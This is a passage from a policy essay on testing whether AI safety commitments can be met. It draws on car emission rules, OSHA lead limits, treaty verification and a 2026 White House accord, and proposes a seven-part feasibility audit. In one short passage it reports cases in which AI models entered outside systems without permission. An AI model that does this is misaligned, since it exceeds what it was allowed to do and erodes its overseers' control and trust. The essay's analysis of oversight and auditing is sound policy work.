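The companies took the agency to court, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court decided *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* in their favour. No car had yet been driven 50,000 miles and still met the 1975 limits, so the agency had relied on predictions from shorter tests. The judges reasoned that wrongly granting an extension would make the air somewhat dirtier for a while, whereas wrongly refusing one might leave a major manufacturer unable to sell its cars, with severe effects on jobs and the economy. They sent the decision back and told the agency to justify its predictions better.

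Ruckelshaus granted the extension that April, but set interim limits that were especially strict in California. Most manufacturers needed catalytic converters to meet them. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Most new American cars had one by the 1975 model year.

The full limits took much longer.

| Pollutant | Original model year | What happened |
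| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | Full limit from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | Full limit from 1981, with temporary waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Looser limit from 1981; original limit phased in from 1994 |

The law failed to meet its own deadlines, but it still produced far cleaner cars, and probably much sooner than a law that required only what manufacturers said they could do.

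Several conditions helped. The limits were in grams per mile, so a laboratory could test whether a car met them. They applied to every company selling cars in the United States, so no manufacturer could gain by ignoring them. The penalty of up to $10,000 per car was more than most cars cost. The chemistry was already known. Lead in petrol would have ruined the converters, so the EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974.

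The agency also had sources other than the companies asking for more time. Converter suppliers had an incentive to say that converters would work, because they wanted to sell them. Honda, then a small carmaker, developed an engine that in tests met the 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a converter. This made it harder for larger companies to argue that nobody could meet the limits.

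A law requiring frontier developers to protect their model weights against the most capable states would meet some of these conditions. It could bind every company selling in a large market, and much of the engineering is known. But no laboratory test can show that a spy agency would fail to steal the weights. Delay would also be more dangerous than it was with cars. When carmakers missed a deadline, Americans breathed dirty air for another year before cleaner cars arrived, but nobody can take back a stolen model. A safer law would set the deadline well before anyone expected to need the protection, and forbid the most dangerous models until that protection was in place.

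The rule that Volkswagen evaded descended from the 1970 law. Technology-forcing rules therefore need tests that resemble real use, because the companies under the most pressure have the most to gain from cheating.

### The paradox of empty promises

The other argument for demanding too much is that campaigners can use a promise against the government that made it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments often ratify human rights treaties for show, since the treaties have no real means of enforcement, but ratification helps establish human rights as a standard by which others can judge them.

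To test the idea, they studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They rated each country every year on a five-point scale of political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and murder by the state, using reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. They estimated how the ratings varied with how many of the six main human rights treaties a country had ratified, and with how many international campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for income, population, trade, democracy and the country's previous level of repression.

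Countries that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, other things being equal. Separate estimates for each of the six treaties were all in the same direction, and five were statistically significant. Countries with more links to international organisations were less repressive. By the main model's estimates, a country would need links to roughly 230 more organisations to offset one more ratified treaty. Countries had links to 495 organisations on average, and the highest number was 3,127.

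The result for organisations remained strong when the researchers allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year, but the result for treaties lost its statistical significance.

One explanation, from Fariss (2017) in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, is that monitoring groups have raised their standards over the years. They look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse, as The Journalist's Resource summarises the argument. A country whose conduct improved could therefore get the same rating as before, or a worse one. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that ratified treaties showed more respect for human rights. This may be because the treaties helped, because better governments were readier to sign, or both.

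Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compared State Department reports on a sample of countries three years before and three years after each ratified the treaty against torture, and found no consistent increase in coverage. But that comparison could easily miss a standard that rose slowly over decades, so the claim that treaties are associated with worse repression now looks doubtful.

The claim about campaigners has a different weakness, which is that the study did not test whether campaigners achieved more in countries that had made the promise. It estimated the effects of treaties and organisations separately, and it predicted that international pressure would work whether or not a country had ratified. The results fit the idea that many empty promises together helped to create a norm that campaigners could use everywhere, but they provide little evidence about whether one government's empty promise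 made that government behave better.

Critics of AI companies have used promises in this way, quoting Anthropic's old policy against its new one, but this did not restore the promise to pause. Such leverage also requires that someone can detect the breach. Human rights groups can interview a prisoner's family, but people outside an AI company have no comparable way to get evidence about its model weights.

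### The compliance debate

If parties usually break promises because they cannot keep them, it makes more sense to help them than to punish them. Chayes and Chayes take roughly this view of treaties. They think that governments usually mean to comply, partly because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests and partly because officials follow rules by habit. They accept that nobody can prove this statistically, since it is unclear how to weigh, for example, Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

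"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) traces most apparent treaty breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which requires laws, inspectors and money. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and experts found that they could not report fully without technical help.

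Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally high but argue that governments may comply with their treaties because they sign few that require much. As an analogy, they imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

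Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Deep treaties are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever would sustain a cut of no more than about 37%.

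Their examples show how little a treaty can require even when states obey it. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Researchers they cite found that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and the signatories often broke it. The United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Italy and Japan built cruisers that exceeded their announced size by 20%. Neither ambiguity nor a lack of capacity explains why a navy would build a ship too large and misreport its size.

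The 1987 missile treaty doesn't fit this theory well, because it was deep but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That may be right, but it also shows how much their measure of depth depends on guessing what states would otherwise have done.

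Each side explains some of the AI record. Chayes and Chayes would expect both the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on wording, and the fact that no company can yet defend against the most capable states. The White House pledges include the kind of easy promise that Downs and colleagues describe, such as reporting what a model can do. The two views also suggest different remedies. Money and expertise would help a company that cannot secure its weights, but not one that would rather spend the money on training.

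The argument about depth also shows why a compliance rate cannot measure what a commitment is worth. Let $b$ be the harm that would occur without the promise, $t$ the level promised and $a$ the level that actually results. The promise's effect is then its depth minus the shortfall:

$$b - a = (b - t) - (a - t)$$

Compliance depends only on the last term, $a - t$. Three invented promises show how misleading that can be.

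| Promise | Harm without it | Promised level | Actual level | Kept? | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 100 | 98 | 98 | Yes | 2 |
| Redundant | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes | 0 |
| Deep | 100 | 10 | 40 | No | 60 |

Two of the three promises were kept, but the broken one prevented nearly all the harm. The American car limits resemble the deep promise, and the whaling quotas were, if anything, worse than the redundant one.

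Estimating $b$ is hard because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. King and Lenox approximated it for Responsible Care by comparing members with similar companies outside the programme. The same comparison would be weak for frontier developers, because there are few of them and nearly all have made similar promises.

The formula also assumes that a promise changes only the behaviour of the party that makes it. If a government believes a company can keep its model weights from every foreign intelligence service, it may not protect them itself. The promise then makes theft more likely, however hard the company tries to prevent it.

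## How to test feasibility before a commitment is adopted

A government that relies on a commitment nobody can meet may find out only after someone has stolen an AI model. Regulators and arms control negotiators have sometimes checked whether a requirement could be met before adopting it. Their methods range from a legal standard of proof to full rehearsals, and several would work for AI.

### Lead dust and the typical company

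US law requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", so judges have had to decide what "feasible" means. The leading case is *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980). OSHA had cut the permitted level of lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, and the lead industry argued that many companies could not meet the new limit.

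The appeals court in Washington set two tests. On technology, OSHA had to show a reasonable possibility that the typical company in an industry could meet the limit in most of its operations. On cost, it had to produce a reasonable estimate and show that the expense probably wouldn't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. OSHA could adopt the rule even if it would ruin some weak companies.

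The judges let OSHA count on equipment that nobody had installed yet, as long as companies had reasonable time to develop it. Smelters that extract lead from ore got ten years. The judges also wanted separate evidence for each industry. They accepted the evidence for smelting and battery-making, but sent the rule back to OSHA for dozens of industries where the evidence was weak.

Once OSHA had shown that compliance was feasible for an industry, the burden of proof shifted to any company that claimed it was impossible in its own plant. The same arrangement would suit AI, because the developer holds most of the information. A regulator would show that a typical frontier developer could build a safeguard, and a developer that claimed it could not would have to disclose its records.

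The court's test is too lenient for AI in one respect. If one battery plant misses the lead limit, workers at other plants are still safe, but a spy agency needs to steal model weights from only one developer. If six companies each have an independent 90% chance of protecting their weights, the chance that all six succeed is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. A rule against theft therefore has to be feasible for the weakest company that holds a dangerous model, not just for the typical one.

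### Practice inspections and seismic trials

Negotiators tried out the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections before they finished the treaty in 1992. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen countries ran practice inspections at chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiating conference in Geneva. Britain also used its own military bases to practise challenge inspections, in which inspectors arrive at short notice at a site that another country suspects.

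The British trials helped to develop "managed access", a set of ways to admit inspectors without revealing secrets. Under the treaty, hosts may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and put papers away, and inspectors may choose at random which rooms to enter. The trials therefore improved the commitment as well as testing it, and eased the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

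However, a trial inspection of a host with nothing to hide can test only whether an honest country can tolerate being inspected. Testing whether inspectors would catch a cheat requires the host to hide something. Neither kind of trial shows whether countries would be willing to request inspections. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

Two governments could hold a similar rehearsal at a data centre, with the host secretly running a banned training job on some days. If inspectors found all 20 of 20 hidden jobs, they could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones, since

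$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, but far better than an engineer's opinion. The result would mean little unless the host's staff tried hard to hide the jobs.

An international group of seismologists, formed in 1976, ran three trials of a worldwide network for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. In 1984, stations in 37 countries exchanged summary measurements of the tremors they recorded. In 1991, the participants exchanged full recordings and analysed them at four data centres, which proved cumbersome. The third trial, which began in 1995 while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, used a single centre.

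In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, with no agreed way to choose. By 1996 negotiators had measurements of what a monitoring network could detect. The network was still unfinished in October 2006, when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than a kiloton. Twenty years of trials could show that monitoring would work, but not make governments want the ban. The test ban treaty has not come into force because the United States, China and several other countries whose approval it needs have not ratified it.

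AI negotiators have no comparable network to build on. They also have less time. The seismologists could spend seven years improving their methods between the first two trials because an earthquake in 1991 looked much like one in 1984.

### An expert review of the biological weapons ban

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention chose a cheaper method. In 1992 and 1993, government experts met four times to review 21 possible measures for verifying the ban, including declarations, satellite images, sampling and visits to laboratories. For each measure, they asked, among other things, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what staff and equipment it needed, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

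The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some could be useful in combination. This was honest but too vague to settle much, because it left open how often a combination would catch a cheat, and discussion alone is a poor way to find that out. The experts' task was also scientific and technical, so they did not have to say what their governments would accept. Diplomats negotiated for years on the basis of the review before the United States rejected their draft.

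A review on paper is still a good way to discard bad ideas early. The experts reviewed 21 measures in less than two years, and nobody could have rehearsed them all.

### What regulators and companies can already do

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) did this kind of review for AI regulation in the United States. They examined whether the government could make four kinds of rule work: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warn that, in their own two professions, computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal and lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

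According to Stanford HAI's article summary *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, to operate, a licensing system would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for testing models before release. Setting these up would take months, if not years. If a law required licences from next January, there might be no agency able to issue them.

Registration, disclosure and auditing face many of the same difficulties. A register needs a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one. Disclosure needs someone who can tell whether what a company disclosed is true, and auditing needs a standard to audit against. Guha and colleagues think the government can reduce these problems by considering feasibility when it designs a rule, so their conclusion is a reason to prepare for the problems rather than to give up on regulating.

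In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) took two checklists that public bodies use when they buy AI systems and asked whether an expert could check a system against each item. They sorted the items into those that experts can check now, those that need technical innovation, and those that need help from other disciplines. Anyone drafting a commitment could sort its clauses the same way in an afternoon.

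Another approach is to look for companies that already do what a rule would require. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the safety and security measures in a draft of the European Union's code of practice with the published documents of more than a dozen AI companies. For most of these measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

A precedent is good evidence that a measure is not absurd, and it makes it hard for another company to say that nobody could do it. But a precedent taken from a published policy shows only what a company says it does, and companies sometimes don't follow their policies. Looking for precedents also helps least with the largest dangers. There was no precedent for level 5 security, for example, because no company had built it.

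### Choosing goals that are ambitious but achievable

Anthropic faced the same problem when it wrote its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. The more ambitious a goal is, the less likely the company is to achieve it. A goal it is certain to reach probably describes work already under way, but staff can't usefully plan for one that the company has no chance of reaching.

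Karnofsky thought the filters against misuse had been a better target for Anthropic than its security standard. His reasons suggest that a proposed goal should require work that would not happen anyway, that the people who would do the work should think they can finish it in time, and that everyone should know what would count as success.

Results can then show whether the goals were really ambitious. Suppose a company says that it chooses goals with about a 70% chance of success. If it sets ten separate goals and meets them all, something is probably wrong with that figure, since

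$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

Anthropic met its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. One early finish doesn't prove that a company's goals are too easy, but a long run of them would suggest that it should set harder ones. A long run could also mean that the company is judging its own work too generously.

A 70% chance is reasonable for a goal but much too low for a safeguard that others rely on.

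### One question for each part

A company, a legislature or a team of negotiators could combine these methods into a feasibility audit of a draft commitment before anyone signs it. The audit covers each of the commitment's seven parts in turn.

| Part | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party | Does the promise name who must act, and does that party control what it promises? | A signature, and a list of everyone else whose help is necessary |
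| Trigger | Would two competent teams agree on whether it has been met? | Separate ratings of several past models |
| Required action | Has anyone done this? If not, what is missing? | A working example, a prototype, or a research plan |
| Means and time | Can the party finish before it needs the safeguard? | Assigned staff and money, delays on similar projects, forecasts of AI progress |
| Evidence of compliance | What would outsiders see if the party kept the promise that they would not see if it broke it? | A rehearsal with hidden violations |
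| Consequence of failure | Who would impose a penalty, and would it outweigh the gain from a breach? | A statute or contract, and past cases |
| Way out | Which likely events would release the party? | The draft applied to recent events |

OpenAI could have asked the trigger question about its framework by having two teams apply the passage on safeguards for High cyber models to an imaginary release. If the teams had disagreed, as OpenAI and the Midas Project later did over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have rewritten a sentence before the release instead of disputing its meaning afterward.

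Past delays are usually better evidence of the means and time a project needs than the project's own schedule. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave Russia and the United States ten years to destroy their stockpiles, but Russia took 20 and the United States 26. If a company's last four security projects each took twice as long as planned, an auditor should double the estimate for the fifth.

The answers also show what to change. If nobody can perform the required action yet, the drafters can promise research by a given date, or promise to hold a model back until the safeguard exists. If only the evidence of compliance is missing, they can leave the promise unchanged and work on a way to provide that evidence. The lack of a penalty can make a company less likely to keep its promise, but it doesn't make the promise infeasible.

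### Multiplying the steps

An if-then commitment succeeds only if several things go right in order. Suppose a company promises to apply a safeguard before it releases a dangerous model. It must recognise that the model is dangerous, have the safeguard ready by then, and actually use it, even if this delays the release. If $R$ stands for recognising the trigger, $S$ for having the safeguard and $A$ for acting, then

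$$P(\text{kept}) = P(R) \times P(S \mid R) \times P(A \mid R, S)$$

With chances of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.14$$

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any company. They show that a promise can have a reasonable chance of success at each step and still have only a one-in-seven chance overall.

Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier steps succeeded, because the steps are not independent. A company with poor tests has probably neglected its safeguards too. Suppose the company recognises the danger in 70% of cases, and the safeguard is ready in 50% of those cases but only 10% of the others. The safeguard is then ready in 38% of all cases (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1). Multiplying by 0.38 instead of 0.5 would count the company's carelessness twice and give an overall estimate of about 11% instead of 14%.

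The same goes for the last step. A company is much more likely to put safety before a release if the safeguard is finished and only has to be switched on, so that is the relevant case to ask its staff about. If they are asked in general, they might imagine a long pause and answer no.

The first two steps depend on the company's ability and the third on its willingness. If the company tries its best throughout, its chance of being able to act is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, which measures feasibility. Reluctance lowers the result from 35% to 14%. A fine could reduce that reluctance, but it would raise the result above 35% only if it also led to better tests or faster work on the safeguard.

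If each of the three figures could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, their product could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so an auditor should be wary of quoting it as a forecast. The product is more useful for finding the weakest step. Adding 0.1 to the chance of recognising the trigger raises it from 14% to 16%, whereas adding 0.1 to the chance of acting raises it to 17.5%.

### The White House accord

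The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a good trial for the audit because its first deadlines are close. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The signatory companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports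 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The 2023 pledges to the White House already included outside testing of models. The accord adds outside assessment of whether a company's controls work, and it gives the board a role. But it had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

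| Deadline | Commitment | Can the companies meet it? | What would meeting it show? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Yes, if necessary by reassigning staff | That the team exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, though perhaps not a well-qualified one | That an outsider has agreed to look |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes | What the company plans to do |
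| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Yes | How much the company asks of itself, if it publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Yes | That directors discussed the subject |

These five items do well on most parts of the audit. Each company answers for itself, the work is familiar, and the trigger is a date, so nobody needs to measure a model. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the December roadmaps must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. Companies could easily cover both briefly in 28 days, but doing it well would be hard.

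Even so, a missed deadline would not be surprising. Six companies each have three tasks to finish by 31 December. If each task independently has a 95% chance of being done on time, the chance of finishing all 18 on time is about 40%. One late contract would therefore be poor evidence of bad faith by the company.

The accord does little to penalize companies that break it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" but nobody announced any way to enforce it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though under its text governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Until then, a company can abandon the accord and face only some embarrassment. A state could perhaps sue a company for falsely claiming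 it had complied, as California has sued OpenAI over other safety assurances.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems fair, because anyone can now ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired.

### None of the dated items would show that a model is safe

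A company could meet all five deadlines and still release a dangerous model in February, or miss them all even though its model is safe, because the five items only commit it to procedures. The accord contains one clear promise about an outcome, and that promise has no deadline.

The promised outcome, that models will not get into other systems in unintended ways, also fails the audit. The companies were not meeting it when they signed. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of such a break-in. Each month, the company would have a 63% chance of at least one break-in. It could promise strong isolation, constant monitoring and prompt disclosure, but no developer today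 can ensure that there will be no break-ins.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire an auditor by 31 December but don't need minimum standards until a month later. The auditor judges whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company sets a standard of reviewing alarms within a week, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even though an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

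The board committee must be independent, but that may not be possible at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who object to a release. Even so, the committee can ask useful questions and record the answers.

### Whether enough auditors exist

The accord calls for auditors to examine AI models. On the day it was signed, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine models so complex.

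*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that six companies can all find suitable auditors by the end of the year. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep access to confidential information, and reports that this did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. They usually assessed a model once and did not reassess it when the company changed it, and few examined how the company made decisions.

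Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the earliest examples. At the second level, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels were not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

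Auditing has advanced since then. In October 2026, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic than an ordinary customer would, although it was assessing the pace of research rather than the company's safety controls. But a careful study of one company still falls far short of six simultaneous audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly found that regulation and technical standards had made auditing at scale only partly workable.

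If a thorough audit kept ten specialists busy all year, six companies would need 60. These specialists would be harder to find than accountants, because they would have to understand AI training, security and biology, and the companies they audit are trying to hire the same people. The accord allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so a company could hire an organisation that already tests its models. This would meet the deadline but would not increase the number of qualified people.

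The companies can therefore hire six auditors by 31 December, but probably not six that could all reach the second level of assurance soon afterwards. A government that wanted that level of assurance from all six would have done better to ask for two or three serious audits first and the rest a year later.

### What has no date

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor.

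A chain of invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of hiring an auditor on time. Suppose the auditor then has a 50% chance of getting enough access, a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw if one exists, and a 60% chance of getting it fixed before it causes harm. The chance that the audit prevents the harm is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \approx 0.11$$

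The December deadline applies only to the hiring, which has a 95% chance of happening. Making the hiring certain would raise the overall probability from 11.4% to 12%. Setting a date for the first report and guaranteeing access would raise it much more.

The government has a natural opportunity to add them. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

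A better version of the audit promise might require each company's auditor to publish, by 30 June 2027, a list of the controls it tested, the number that failed, and any access the company refused. Each company controls whether it signs a contract with an auditor on these terms, and outsiders could see whether the report had appeared. The report could reveal that a model was badly guarded, though it wouldn't prove that one was safe.

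### Feasibility changes with effort

A feasibility audit done before anyone has tried hard to meet a commitment may be too pessimistic. In 1974 OSHA set a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The industry insisted it could not meet the limit, but most manufacturers did within about two years, at a fraction of the forecast cost. The Clean Air Act had a similar effect on carmakers. If regulators had required only what was possible at the time, they would have set much weaker standards.

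An auditor can guard against this by stating the conditions behind each answer. For example, instead of writing "Level 5 security is not feasible", the auditor could write "No company can reach level 5 by 2028 with its present security budget while training across several sites". The second version is more useful to a legislator, who can see from it what more money, more time or a different way of training might change.

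Review dates help because feasibility judgments go out of date. Every six months, a commission could reassess the items it had judged infeasible and move any that somebody had since built a working version of to the list of duties. Even six months is slow given how often developers release models. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major events, such as a new model or a serious incident. Companies could use a review to weaken a promise as well as strengthen it. Requiring a public board vote to weaken a promise would discourage this, though it might make companies more cautious about what they promise.

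### Companies know most and can plead incapacity

A developer knows better than anyone what its engineers could do, but it saves money if regulators underestimate them. The vinyl chloride manufacturers may not have been lying, since people who would have to pay for a change tend to notice the difficulties first.

Outside auditors are the obvious choice for testing feasibility. They can also consult security suppliers and competitors, much as the EPA could consult converter suppliers and Honda in the 1970s. Suppliers may exaggerate what is possible, so a safeguard that a competitor has already built is better evidence. Under a burden of proof like OSHA's, a company claiming that a commitment is infeasible would also have to produce its internal estimates.

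The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Six frontier developers would be very large clients for a small new profession. They suggest disclosing financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and other ways of paying auditors. If a public body paid auditors from a levy on all developers, that would remove the worst conflict of interest, but the body would still need the knowledge to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

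Employees are another source of information, if the law protects them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. Those employees might have given an auditor information that no roadmap would contain.

### Audits favour modest promises

The most troubling objection is that a company can pass a feasibility audit by promising very little. Every item in the December schedule passes easily for this reason. Suppose a modest promise would prevent 2 units of harm and has a 95% chance of success, while a demanding one would prevent 60 units and has a 30% chance. Auditors who considered only the chance of success would wrongly choose the modest promise, which prevents 1.9 units of harm on average, over the demanding one, which prevents 18.

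Listing firm duties separately from stated ambitions avoids some of this. The first list is for items that others will rely on and that the company is very likely to achieve. The second is for items worth attempting even though they are unlikely to succeed, and auditors should judge it by how much harm the items could prevent as well as by how many the company achieves. Governments would know not to rely on the second list, so a failed ambition would not leave a laboratory unguarded.

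Companies will be tempted to put everything difficult on the list of ambitions, where nobody can penalise them. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, moved the most demanding safeguards out of the list that binds the company. Attaching a duty to each ambition would partly solve this. A company that hopes to build level 5 security could promise to spend a stated amount on it each year. An accountant could check that it did, though the company might still spend the money badly.

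The company could also promise not to train models above a stated capability until the security exists. Like the old promise to pause, this would require only restraint, so it would pass the question about required action. A measurable trigger would still be hard to write, and the company would have to be willing to fall behind competitors.
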